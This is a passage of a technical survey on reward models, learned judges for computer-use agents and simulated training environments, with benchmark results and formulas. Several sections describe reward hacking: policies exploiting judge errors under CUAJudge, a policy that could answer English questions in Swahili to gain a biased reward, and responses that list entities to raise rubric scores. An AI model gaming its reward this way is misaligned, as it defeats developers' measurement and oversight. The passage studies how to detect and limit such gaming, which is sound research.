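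*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compared reward models trained on different preference datasets and tested them all on the UltraFeedback dataset. Two safety-related datasets produced fairly wide score gaps between answers, but their comparisons had little connection to those in the test. Reward models trained on them did worse than one trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which had the closest connection. Training on UltraFeedback itself worked best because it also produced much wider gaps. Coverage therefore helped explain accuracy on real data, as the theory predicts, but was not sufficient alone.

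The size of the drop depends on the shift. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which randomly replacing some of the words in the answers reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. It also reports drops of up to 7% for the implicit rewards of DPO-trained models on answers from a different policy. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow varied preferences about style, the best of 24 models reached only 70% on pairs of answers and 49% when choosing the best of several.

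To test reward models in other languages, researchers use professional translations of RewardBench, which *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) combines with the English original to cover 23 languages. *mR3* (2025) reports that reward models have generally done worse outside English, although *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer ones beat the earlier baselines. Measuring accuracy within each language can miss a bias toward one language. If a reward model added one point to every answer in Swahili, it would still rank pairs of Swahili answers correctly, but a policy could earn the extra point by replying to English questions in Swahili.

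### Reward models that reason before scoring

Many newer reward models write an assessment before giving a verdict. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing reasoning or rubric-based models of this kind with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that only produces a score. All six scored below the Skywork model's 93.9% on the original RewardBench, but five scored above its 72.4% on RM-Bench, which varies the style and length of the answers. Writing an assessment may therefore make a model less dependent on surface features, though the models also differ in their training data.

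The kind of reasoning also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained models either to check an answer against many criteria or to solve the problem before judging. Before reinforcement learning, checking many criteria raised accuracy on preferences by 1.1 points over their baseline but lowered accuracy on facts by 2.0. Solving first lowered accuracy on preferences by 2.3 points and raised it on facts by 0.6. Their combined model, Mix-GRM, learned to choose between the two approaches and averaged 79.4% over five benchmarks after reinforcement learning, compared with 76.5% for the score-only model.

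That lead does not hold everywhere. *RMGAP* found that score-only models offered the best balance of accuracy and consistency, while models that generate a judgement did much worse on writing. Reasoning over many samples also takes a lot of compute. Mix-GRM generates about 730 tokens per comparison, so labelling 100,000 new pairs takes about 73 million tokens.

Higher benchmark scores again helped more with selecting answers than with training. Mix-GRM scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek-GRM-16B across the five benchmarks, but when each model labelled preference pairs for DPO, the resulting policies differed by 1.0 point on instruction following and 0.8 points on mathematics. When selecting the best of ten answers to MATH problems, Mix-GRM reached 43.2%, compared with 37.7% and 35.2% for two other reasoning models.

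### Learning to tell policies apart

In July 2025 Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, proposed a way to train a reward model mostly without judgements. Their method, POLAR, samples two answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ to a prompt $x$ from one language model and an answer $b$ from another. The reward model takes two answers at a time and learns to give a higher score to the pair with the same author, by reducing the loss

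$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big).$$

Sampling produces these labels automatically, so the training set can be very large. The reward model then learns from human rankings which differences matter. Once trained, it scores a policy's answer by how closely the answer resembles a reference answer of the desired kind.

POLAR, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, chose the human-preferred answer 81.0% of the time on science and engineering questions, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier model. For creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. Training Llama 3.1 8B with POLAR raised its average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3. Training it with the strongest competitor, which has 72 billion parameters, raised the average to 49.6.

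Part of the advantage comes from the reference answers. In Dou and colleagues' control experiments on another policy, an ordinary reward model raised the average from 56.5 to 59.7. Adding references raised it to 60.8, and adding the new pre-training raised it to 63.2. Training the policy to imitate the same references left the average at 56.4. Using the references to score the policy's own samples therefore helped far more than imitating them. But every new prompt needs a reference answer, so this method is harder to extend to new prompts than an ordinary reward model.

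POLAR also shows that reward models with similar scores on a preference test can differ substantially in their training results. A version with 1.8 billion parameters predicted human choices about as well as the larger one, but training with it raised Llama's score only to 52.7, compared with 56.3 for the larger one. Reward models without the pre-training were also competitive at predicting preferences but did much worse in reinforcement learning.

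### Testing before the shift exists

The answers in a fixed test come from people and models that existed when researchers built it, so nobody can collect in advance the answers that reinforcement learning will later produce. A rare overrated answer, like the one-in-10,000 example in the theory section, hardly affects a test score, even if training later makes it the policy's usual reply. Best-of-n stays much closer to the reference policy, which probably helps explain why benchmarks predict its results so much better.

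Developers can still use a fixed test to rule out a bad reward model and measure its sensitivity to changes that researchers think of, such as translation or a new format. Before training starts, they can measure some of what the test misses by sampling answers from the starting policy, checking how widely their scores vary, and having a trusted judge label some pairs. For the training run, Zhao recommends tracking the reward model's accuracy and calibration (whether its stated probabilities match how often it is right) and reading the answers with extreme scores. Each check of accuracy on the policy's latest answers needs new judgements, so detecting the shift requires collecting labels throughout training.

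## Computer-use agents: a learned judge in place of a programmed check

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. A program can check the result of many of its tasks, whereas chatbot developers rarely have such a check. For example, if the task is to make the title of the third slide bold, a script can open the saved file and read the formatting. Researchers can therefore train a policy on a learned judge's scores, run the script on the same attempts and see when the judge and the script disagree.

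Coverage is also hard to achieve in these tasks, because each click changes the next screen and a new policy soon reaches states that no labelled trajectory contains. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *SeekJudge* that trajectories have grown from tens of steps to hundreds, and a single mistake can decide the outcome. If each step of a 20-step task has a 5% chance of an error that the agent never repairs, only 36% of attempts succeed, yet most steps in a failed attempt look correct.

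### How judges and programs compare with people

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 language-model judges with six experts, who labelled 1,302 trajectories from four web agents as successes or failures. No judge reached a precision of 70%, where precision is the share of accepted trajectories that had succeeded. The benchmarks' own programmed checks had a precision of 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of the successful trajectories, a measure called recall.

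Judges often accepted failures because they relied on the agent's account of its own work. One agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. The programs rejected successes over trivial differences. One required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

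These errors push measured success rates in opposite directions. The table shows them for WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites such as a shop and a forum.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Programmed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

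Both the judge and the program ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked them the other way round.

Judges have improved since then. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), people examined 480 trajectories that a judge had accepted as training data and found that 475 were full successes. But a judge's precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. A judge that accepts 80% of successes and 15% of failures has a precision of 84% when half of attempts succeed, but 37% when 10% do. A policy learning unfamiliar software starts with a low success rate, so more of its accepted attempts will be failures.

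### A judge trained on one application

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge on trajectories from the Chrome browser and used it to teach a policy five other applications. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 860 evaluations by GPT-4o. It read every screenshot in a trajectory and marked each step correct or incorrect. Another model generated practice tasks that became harder as the policy improved. Nobody had written checks for these tasks, and the judge was the only source of reward.

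On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with programmed checks, average success on the five applications rose from 11.3% to 32.2% with a separate policy for each application. It reached 34.5% after the researchers combined what those policies had learned into one policy and trained it further.

The success of training depended on the quality of the judge. On the code editor VS Code, the policy started at 13.0%. Training with a general-purpose 72-billion-parameter model as the judge lowered this to 10.1% or 11.6%, depending on the method, while training with the specialised judge raised it to between 23.2% and 37.7%. The general-purpose model's precision on OSWorld trajectories was 26.8% when it read every screenshot, compared with 73.9% for the specialised judge.

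This is direct evidence for the coverage claim, since judgements about one application produced useful rewards in five others. However, the tasks were fairly simple, and Sun and colleagues note that a human expert could finish them in fewer than 20 steps. They also didn't compare against a policy trained on programmed checks, so their results don't show how much such checks would have added.

### Milestones and required evidence

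Two judges from 2026, OS-Themis and CUAJudge, are designed to avoid accepting failed attempts. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the judging among several models. One picks the milestones that a successful attempt must reach, and another checks each milestone against the screenshots before and after the relevant step. A reviewer then looks for missing milestones and weak evidence before a final model gives the verdict.

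The reviewer raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% but lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%. The researchers preferred this version because accepting a failure rewards the wrong behaviour. But the judge became useless when they made it too strict by replacing the final model with a rule that every milestone check must pass. Recall fell to 5%, because agents often make a mistake and recover.

OS-Themis also improved training data by selecting the trajectories it classified as successful from 15,110 that agents had generated on Android. Imitating the selected trajectories raised success on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, by 6.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and 5.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Imitating all the trajectories made both policies worse, so the gain came from the judge's selection rather than the additional training.

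*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUAJudge, which lists what the task requires, compares the environment before and after the attempt, and must cite particular screenshots and actions to support its verdict on each requirement. To test it during training, people judged 288 trajectories from three successive rounds and agreed with CUAJudge on 93.7% of them. Its precision in the three rounds was 98.0%, 89.1% and 95.8%. Xue and colleagues took these results as a sign that the policy had found no shortcuts to exploit. Wan and colleagues later trained policies against the same judge and found that those policies did exploit shortcuts.

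### How SeekJudge finds the decisive screenshot

Wan and colleagues argue that a judge can overlook the decisive screenshot when it reads many at once. They tested this on 123 trajectories in which one screenshot was enough to determine the outcome. The judge always received that screenshot, plus a varying number of others from the same trajectory. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 68 to 61 as the number of other screenshots grew. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not lower the score, so the competing content caused the fall, not the length of the input.

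Their own judge, SeekJudge, therefore separates finding the evidence from reading it. One 9-billion-parameter model plays four roles:

- Condense describes in a few lines how each action changed the screen.
- Ground names the button or other element that each action hit.
- Seek reads the resulting text timeline and asks questions about particular screenshots.
- Analyze answers each question from a single screenshot.

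Seek and Analyze can exchange questions and answers for up to eight rounds. In the slide example, the timeline might show that the agent clicked the bold button but not which text it had selected. Seek could then ask Analyze whether the title was highlighted just before the click.

To create the training data, a person first scored about 20 trajectories in detail. A coding agent used them to revise the written success criteria until a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the trajectories acceptably. The coding agent also tuned a separate prompt, which governs what Seek asks and when it stops, on descriptions of about 1,000 trajectories by another AI agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash then used these prompts to judge about 11,000 existing trajectories from phones, desktop computers and the web. The 9-billion-parameter model learned to imitate their recorded work.

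The 20 human labels thus helped define success, but the ability to recognise it in 1,473 applications came from the larger models, as did any consistent errors. The distillation data shared no task goals with the benchmarks or training environments used for testing.

### Turning judgements into a reward

SeekJudge gives each trajectory seven scores from 0 to 100, including scores for how much of the task the agent completed, how reliable the evidence of success is and how many steps the agent wasted. A small regression model combines the scores into one number, $S$. Reinforcement learning uses only five of the scores, because the other two describe the task and are the same for every attempt.

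SeekJudge also puts each step into one of nine classes worth between −0.15 and +0.15. If $s_k$ is the score of step $k$ in a trajectory of $N$ steps, the reward is

$$R=S+\frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}s_k.$$

Suppose $S$ is 0.80 for a ten-step attempt. Two steps complete parts of the task and score 0.15 each, one harmful step scores −0.15, another step repairs the damage and scores 0.05, and the remaining six score 0. The average step score is 0.02, so the reward is 0.84. Averaging the step scores prevents the policy from increasing its reward just by taking more steps.

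The policy makes eight attempts at each task, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. If it succeeds 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 43% of groups, and a pass-or-fail check gives it nothing to learn from. SeekJudge can still score a nearly complete attempt higher than one that made little progress. Razin and colleagues analysed this advantage of varied scores for chatbots. It depends on the differences in score reflecting real progress.

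The reward depended partly on the programmed check. Wan and colleagues fitted the regression model used in reinforcement learning on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policies, which the check had labelled. They also tested a version fitted without those attempts, using one policy on presentation tasks. Training with this version gave 36.5% success on held-out tasks, compared with 38.8% for the usual version and 30.4% for training on the programmed check.

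### Training on the judge or on the check

The main comparison covered two policies, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, in three OSWorld domains (the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and operating-system tasks). The researchers trained a separate copy of each policy for each combination of domain and reward source. They measured success in every run with the programmed check, which should favour the copies trained on it. The table shows averages across the three domains.

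| Source of reward | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, test tasks | Qwen, training tasks | Qwen, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed check | 46.6% | 22.9% | 56.2% | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 38.9% | 28.0% | 48.9% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 37.7% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 17.6% | 22.5% | 42.8% | 25.6% |

Across both policies, test success was 3.3 points higher with SeekJudge than with the programmed check, with a standard error of 1.15 points. The difference was 5.1 points for UI-TARS and 1.5 points for Qwen. The Qwen difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 1.6 points when calculated the same way over three domains. SeekJudge did worse than the check in one of the six settings, Qwen on operating-system tasks.

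On the training tasks, SeekJudge's policies scored about 7.5 points lower than those trained on the programmed check, though they scored higher on the test tasks. This suggests that the policies trained on the check learned more that was specific to the training tasks. The graded reward explains only part of SeekJudge's lead on the test tasks. On Impress, UI-TARS scored 35.9% on those tasks when trained with a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge, compared with 30.4% when trained with the programmed check.

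The experiment was small, with 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks per domain, so a single operating-system test task was worth more than 8 points of test success. Wan and colleagues estimated the standard error from three pairs of runs. It covers variation between repeated runs but not the choice of tasks, and another set of tasks might give a different result.

The runs were also short, at 75 training steps, and each test figure is an average of five evaluations during the run, not the final policy's result. Training with SeekJudge gave higher success at all five, but success with the programmed check was still rising steadily, so longer training might have narrowed or reversed the difference. The results support using SeekJudge where no programmed check exists, but they are weak evidence for replacing a working check with it.

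### When the judge reports more progress than the check

During training, Wan and colleagues evaluated every attempt with both the judge and the programmed check. $J$ is the percentage of attempts that pass the judge, and $G$ is the percentage that pass the check. If $J$ rises faster than $G$, that may be a sign of reward hacking. The table gives the changes over 75 steps for the Qwen policy, the only one for which they reported this measure.

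| Source of reward | Rise in $J$, points | Rise in $G$, points | $J-G$ at the start | $J-G$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |
| Programmed check | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The check confirmed 69% of the improvement measured by SeekJudge, but only 17% of the improvement measured by CUAJudge. CUAJudge accepted fewer attempts than the check at the start of training and many more at the end.

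The difference $J-G$ equals the percentage of attempts that only the judge accepted minus the percentage that only the check accepted. By the end of the CUAJudge runs, at least 17.7% of attempts therefore passed the judge but failed the check. Errors can also cancel out. If a judge wrongly accepted 20% of attempts and wrongly rejected another 20%, $J-G$ would be zero.

On the training tasks, $G$ still rose under CUAJudge, so there was no overoptimisation by that measure. On the test tasks, however, average success was lower at step 75 than at step 15 with both CUAJudge and OS-Themis. $J-G$ rose by only 2.9 points with OS-Themis, so a small gap did not guarantee good performance on new tasks.

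Offline accuracy would not have revealed the difference between CUAJudge and SeekJudge. On OmniGUIRewardBench, a set of 1,409 trajectories that Li and colleagues built to test OS-Themis and other judges, SeekJudge had an F1 score of 85.1 and CUAJudge had 83.8. OS-Themis scored 73.7 with a small model, yet its unconfirmed rise was the smallest of the three. As in the chatbot benchmarks, the test trajectories come from models that never trained against the judge, whereas comparing $J$ with $G$ during training measures errors on the trajectories that the policy produces.

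It is unclear why Xue and colleagues found no such problem with CUAJudge. They generated 256 new tasks for each application in every round and used a KL penalty. Wan and colleagues reused at most 24 tasks per domain without a penalty, which gave the policy more chances to exploit an error by the judge on a particular task. The standards also differed, since Xue and colleagues compared the judge with people and Wan and colleagues compared it with a program. No experiment has separated these explanations.

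### When the programmed check is wrong

Some of the unconfirmed improvement may have been real, because the programmed check also makes mistakes. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues had Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.5, judge about 1,000 trajectories. Its verdict differed from the programmed check's on 71. A person reviewed these cases without knowing the source of each verdict, and agreed with Codex on 48 and with the check on 23.

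The check was therefore wrong on roughly 5% of the trajectories, not counting any errors that Codex shared. Mistakes at that rate could account for SeekJudge's unconfirmed rise of 4.2 points, but they are unlikely to explain CUAJudge's rise of 25 points unless training made the disputed cases much more common. The judge in that test was Codex, so the review doesn't show that SeekJudge was right when it disagreed with the check.

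Having a model write the checks makes them easier to produce but doesn't remove the errors. In *SCALECUA* (2026), experts agreed with model-written checks on 82.5% of 160 trajectories.

A judge can gather better evidence by inspecting the application itself. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge that did this wrongly accepted 7.7% of failed AndroidWorld attempts, compared with 15.4% for a judge that relied on screenshots. The inspecting judge gave a definite verdict on only 82% of attempts, so it suits developers who can discard the rest. More generally, detecting reward hacking from transcripts alone is unreliable. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports 36% accuracy for a detector that used only transcripts and 96% for one that used records from the evaluation system.

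These results concern finished trajectories and don't show that a judge will stay accurate while a policy trains against it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the policy's own trajectories to keep up as the policy changes. The survey still lists accuracy under sustained optimisation as an unsolved problem.

### Extra credit only for correct answers

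A developer who has a reliable check can use it to limit what a learned or approximate score can reward. In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions about long collections of documents. Each question required a chain of facts about people, places or events. The reward combined the correctness of the final answer with a rubric score, which measured the share of entities in the chain that the response mentioned.

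The danger is that a policy can raise its rubric score by listing names from the documents without working out the answer. The researchers therefore gave rubric credit only to responses with correct answers. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ for the rubric score, rescaled so that the best response to each question scores 1, the reward was

$$R=c\,(0.7+0.3\,q).$$

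A wrong answer that names every entity gets a reward of 0 under this rule. Under the alternative, $0.7c+0.3q$, it gets 0.3, while a wrong answer that names no entities gets 0. Training then reinforces naming more entities, even though both answers are wrong.

A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3 across five benchmarks before training. Training raised the average to 57.1 with rubric credit for every response and to 59.0 with rubric credit only for correct ones. Without rubric credit, the trained model averaged 53.7, so the rubric was useful in both forms. These figures come from the best version saved in each run, and the researchers ran three of the five benchmarks only once.

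The version that gave rubric credit to every response ended training with the higher combined reward because wrong answers also received credit, although its answers were less often correct and its rubric scores were lower. For example, suppose a policy trained this way answers half the questions correctly and has an average rubric score of 0.80. Its average reward is $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.8=0.59$. Under the stricter rule, a policy that answers 55% correctly, with an average rubric score of 0.85 on those answers, averages $0.55\times(0.7+0.3\times0.85)=0.53$.

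The same rule could apply to computer use, with the programmed check deciding which attempts succeeded and a learned judge ranking the successes. But the policy would again have nothing to learn from when all eight attempts fail. SeekJudge gives partial credit in that case, at the risk of rewarding attempts that only look close to success.

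## Simulated environments: generating outcomes as well as rewards

SeekJudge and the other computer-use judges scored a policy's attempts at tasks on working software. In a simulated environment, a language model instead writes the software's responses to the policy's actions, and a model then decides whether the attempt succeeded. If the task is to order a stain remover, the language model writes the search results, the product page and the order confirmation.

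The idea comes from model-based reinforcement learning, which trains a policy inside a learned model of its environment, called a world model. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied it to games and simulated control tasks in a 2018 paper on world models, as did the later Dreamer systems.

Simulation removes the need to run a separate machine for every attempt, and it lets a policy try actions that would be irreversible on a live website. But a simulator's error can do more damage than a judge's, because it also changes what happens next. If the simulator confirms an order that the shop would have refused, the rest of the trajectory follows from a state that could not occur.

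### Predicting what a program will score

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used simulation to train policies that do machine-learning research. The policy receives a task from a past Kaggle competition, writes a program to solve it, reads the result and revises the program, with up to four turns. Its reward is the percentile that its predictions would have reached on the competition's leaderboard. Generating many programs at once takes little compute, but each program needs its own GPU for up to 20 minutes, so running the programs takes most of the compute used in training.

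Their method, World Model RL, replaces most of these executions with predictions by a language model that reads the program. The model checks eight things, including whether the files and columns exist, whether the program would finish in time and how good the solution is. It combines the results into a score and writes any predicted error message for the policy to read on its next turn. For example, one program used the literal text "DATA_DIR" as a folder name, and the model predicted the resulting "file not found" error.

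The simulator is the same language model that the policy started from, and it stays frozen during training. Any improvement therefore can't come from a stronger teacher. Sharma and colleagues had objected that in much of the earlier evidence for AI feedback, the improvement could have come from one.

### Why bias leaves a permanent error

Yang and colleagues split the predicted reward for a trajectory $\tau$ into three parts:

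$$\hat r(\tau)=r(\tau)+b(\tau)+\xi(\tau).$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $b$ is the bias and $\xi$ is random noise that averages zero. Suppose a program's true reward is 0.40, and the simulator's predictions for it average 0.60. The bias is then 0.20, and a single prediction of 0.65 also contains 0.05 of noise.

The policy makes eight attempts at each task, and training subtracts their average score, so a bias shared by all eight cancels out, but one that differs between attempts does not. If two programs have true scores of 0.30 and 0.50 and the simulator overrates both by 0.20, the better one still scores higher. If it overrates only the weaker one, by 0.30, the scores become 0.60 and 0.50, and training reinforces the weaker one.

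To see how this affects a whole run, let $\delta_t$ be the gap between the best possible average reward and the policy's average reward after $t$ updates. With a step size of $\alpha$, Yang and colleagues' proof gives

$$\delta_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac{\alpha\mu}{4}\Big)\delta_t+8\alpha M^2B^2+L\alpha^2V.$$

$B$ is the largest bias and $V$ is the variance of the update, which includes the simulator's noise. The constants $\mu$, $M$ and $L$ describe how the policy's performance responds to changes in its parameters. The guaranteed progress stops when the amount that training removes from the gap, $\alpha\mu\delta/4$, equals the amount that the errors add. This happens at

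$$\delta=\frac{32M^2B^2}{\mu}+\frac{4L\alpha V}{\mu}.$$

Smaller steps reduce the effect of noise, because the second term contains $\alpha$. The first term contains neither the step size nor the number of updates, so only a less biased simulator can lower it. For example, suppose each update removes 1% of the gap and bias adds 0.001. A gap of 0.50 falls to about 0.25 after 100 updates and 0.10 after 500, where it stays. Halving the step size halves both the reduction and the amount added by bias, so the gap approaches the same 0.10 more slowly.

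This is a worst-case bound, and its proof assumes that the policy never gets stuck on a mediocre solution.

### Two corrections from a few real executions

World Model RL still executes the programs in about 10% of groups, where a group is the eight attempts at one task. The developer can estimate the simulator's errors by comparing the predicted and true scores in these groups.

The first correction fits a curve that maps predicted scores to true scores as accurately as possible while never giving a higher prediction a lower corrected score. Five invented pairs of scores illustrate this monotone correction.

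| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Program 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| True score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Corrected score | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The true scores rise with the predictions except for programs 2 and 3, which are in the wrong order. The method replaces both true scores with their average, 0.25, and leaves the others unchanged. A new program with a predicted score of 0.65 lies halfway between programs 3 and 4, so its corrected score is halfway between 0.25 and 0.40, or about 0.33. In the actual runs, Yang and colleagues waited for 200 pairs before fitting the curve and refitted it after every 64 new pairs. Xia and colleagues apply the same principle when they correct AI labels with a small human sample.

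Yang and colleagues prove that this correction shrinks the bias term towards zero, but only if the bias depends only on the true score. A simulator that overrates long programs breaks this condition. If it gives 0.70 both to a short program worth 0.60 and to a long one worth 0.20, the correction has to give them the same new score. The correction also can't reverse the order of two programs in a group, so it mainly changes how strongly training reinforces the programs the simulator scores highest. The kind of error that causes reward hacking can therefore remain after the correction.

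The other correction gives executed groups more weight, because their scores contain no simulator noise. The weight rises when the corrected predictions fit the true scores badly. Yang and colleagues argue that training would then rely on the executed groups and resemble ordinary reinforcement learning. However, they cap the weight at four times that of a predicted group, so with one executed group among eight, the predicted groups still supply 64% of the total weight even when the simulator is useless.

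### Results for research policies and a robot arm

The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter policy on competitions outside the training set. Both benchmarks measure average leaderboard percentile, and every final test ran the programs.

| Source of reward | MLE-Dojo | DSBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 9.6 | 23.9 | – |
| Real execution | 18.8 | 31.2 | 1,174 |
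| Predicted rewards alone | 16.1 | 28.0 | 330 |
| Predicted and real, uncorrected | 16.8 | 29.5 | not reported |
| Predicted and real, corrected | 21.6 | 32.8 | 349 |

Predicted rewards alone produced 71% of the gain from real execution on MLE-Dojo and 56% on DSBench. Adding real scores for some groups helped only a little until Yang and colleagues corrected the predictions. The monotone correction alone raised the results to 19.4 and 31.7, compared with 18.0 and 31.2 for the weighting alone, so correcting the bias mattered more.

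The corrected mixture cut the compute used by a factor of 3.4. Its lead over real execution is harder to explain, since in theory the two should only converge to the same result. The MLE-Dojo test has just 14 competitions, and averaging eight attempts at each doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. But the corrected mixture also led on both benchmarks with the 4-billion-parameter policy, scoring 16.4 against 15.2 for real execution on the first and 28.8 against 25.7 on the second. The evidence that the corrections recover what prediction alone loses is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve on real execution.

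Yang and colleagues also trained a policy to control a robot arm in a physics simulator. In this experiment only the reward came from a learned model, which estimated task progress from eight frames of each attempt. The policy succeeded in 37.4% of test attempts before reinforcement learning. This rose to 38.3% with training on actual success or failure, 39.2% with training on predicted progress, and 41.2% with both combined using the two corrections.

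Predicted progress thus did about as well as the real outcome, but neither helped much alone. The advantage of predicted progress may be that it gives partial credit for failed attempts, as with SeekJudge. The experiment is evidence about learned judges of real trajectories, since the frames came from attempts that the policy had made. Combining the two signals also didn't save any attempts, because the combined version used the success or failure of every one.

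### A simulator that writes each page

In *World Model RL*'s main experiment, the environment returns a score or an error message. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to generate every state of a longer interaction. They tested this system, DreamGym, on WebShop, an online shop; ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text; and WebArena, the self-hosted websites on which Lù and colleagues tested judges.

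The simulator is an 8-billion-parameter language model. At each step it reads the task, the interaction so far and several similar steps from a store of past experience. It reasons about what the policy's action would do, then writes the next state and the reward. The state is a short list of what is on the page, without the underlying code. The reward is 1 if the policy completes the task and 0 otherwise.

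The same model also invents tasks by varying those the policy sometimes completes. It ranks tasks by the variance of the rewards across several attempts. If four of eight attempts succeed, the variance is 0.25, while one success in eight gives 0.11 and eight successes give 0. This rule selects tasks that suit the policy's current ability, provided the simulator judges success correctly, since a task it judges erratically would also have a high variance.

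The table gives success rates averaged over three policies, all trained with the same policy-gradient method.

| Training | Real steps during reinforcement learning | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Simulation only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| Simulation, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Training only in simulation nearly matched real training on WebShop but fell 5.5 points short on ALFWorld. Adding a short period of real training afterwards raised the results above those of real training alone. This combination's lead was smaller with PPO, another training method, at 3.8 points on WebShop and 0.4 on ALFWorld.

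The WebArena result is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues could run only four real sessions at a time and had to reset the websites by hand, so the policy trained in the real environment had poor conditions for learning. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% for the policies trained in simulation, but its reported results range from 9.1% to 14.5%.

The method still relied on real data, even though reinforcement learning itself used no real steps. Chen and colleagues trained the simulator on 3,600 to 5,200 recorded trajectories per environment, or roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real steps at about ten steps each. But developers can collect such recordings once, often from public sources, and reuse them for many policies. Policies trained in a simulator built from only 10,000 real steps still succeeded more than half the time on WebShop.

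### How small errors add up

Chen and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's total reward in the real environment and in the simulated one by

$$\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The largest error in the reward for one step is $\varepsilon_R$, the largest error in the probability of what happens next is $\varepsilon_P$, and the highest reward for one step is $R_{\max}$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later, so a policy with $\gamma=0.9$ has a planning horizon of roughly ten steps.

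Suppose both errors are 0.01 and $R_{\max}$ is 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the reward error contributes 0.1 to the bound and the state error contributes 1.8, out of a maximum total reward of 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, they contribute 1 and 198, so the state error's contribution alone exceeds the maximum total reward of 100. The state error's contribution grows with the square of how far ahead the policy looks, whereas the reward error's grows only in proportion.

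Chen and colleagues take the bound to mean that a simulator needs reliable rewards and plausible transitions but doesn't have to copy the original environment exactly. They are right about the page's underlying code, which the simulator leaves out. But $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest error over all states and actions, so the bound still requires nearly exact predictions of the simplified page. Their test of the simulator, in which GPT-4o rated 100 trajectories for qualities such as consistency, doesn't measure this error.

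### Imitating trajectories that never happened

A developer can also skip the interaction and have a language model write the whole trajectory in a single response. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 or o4-mini a list of tools, the rules for using them and one example trajectory. The model wrote a new user request, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the tools' replies. A program repaired formatting errors and discarded calls to tools that didn't exist, but nothing checked whether the replies were right.

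This turned about 5,000 example trajectories of airline and retail customer service into 90,000, and 76 office tasks into 30,000. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, an 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 23.8% before training, 35.7% after imitating the examples and 49.3% after imitating the simulated trajectories. With equal numbers of trajectories, training on simulated ones worked about as well as training on real ones on two groups of benchmarks and better on τ²-Bench. Most of the advantage came from having more simulated trajectories.

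The gain may come as much from the teacher models as from the simulation. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the agent's decisions as well as the tools' replies, and both score higher on τ²-Bench than any of the policies trained on their output. The experiment doesn't include a comparison with an equal number of real trajectories from the same two models, which would separate the two effects.

Li, Inan and colleagues also used o4-mini as a simulator for reinforcement learning. It wrote the tools' replies at each step and decided at the end whether the policy had succeeded. On office tasks with two applications, training in the simulator raised the success rate from 57.8% to 64.7%, compared with 60.8% for training in the real environment. With three applications, the rate rose from 27.3% to 34.5%, compared with 28.6% in the real environment.

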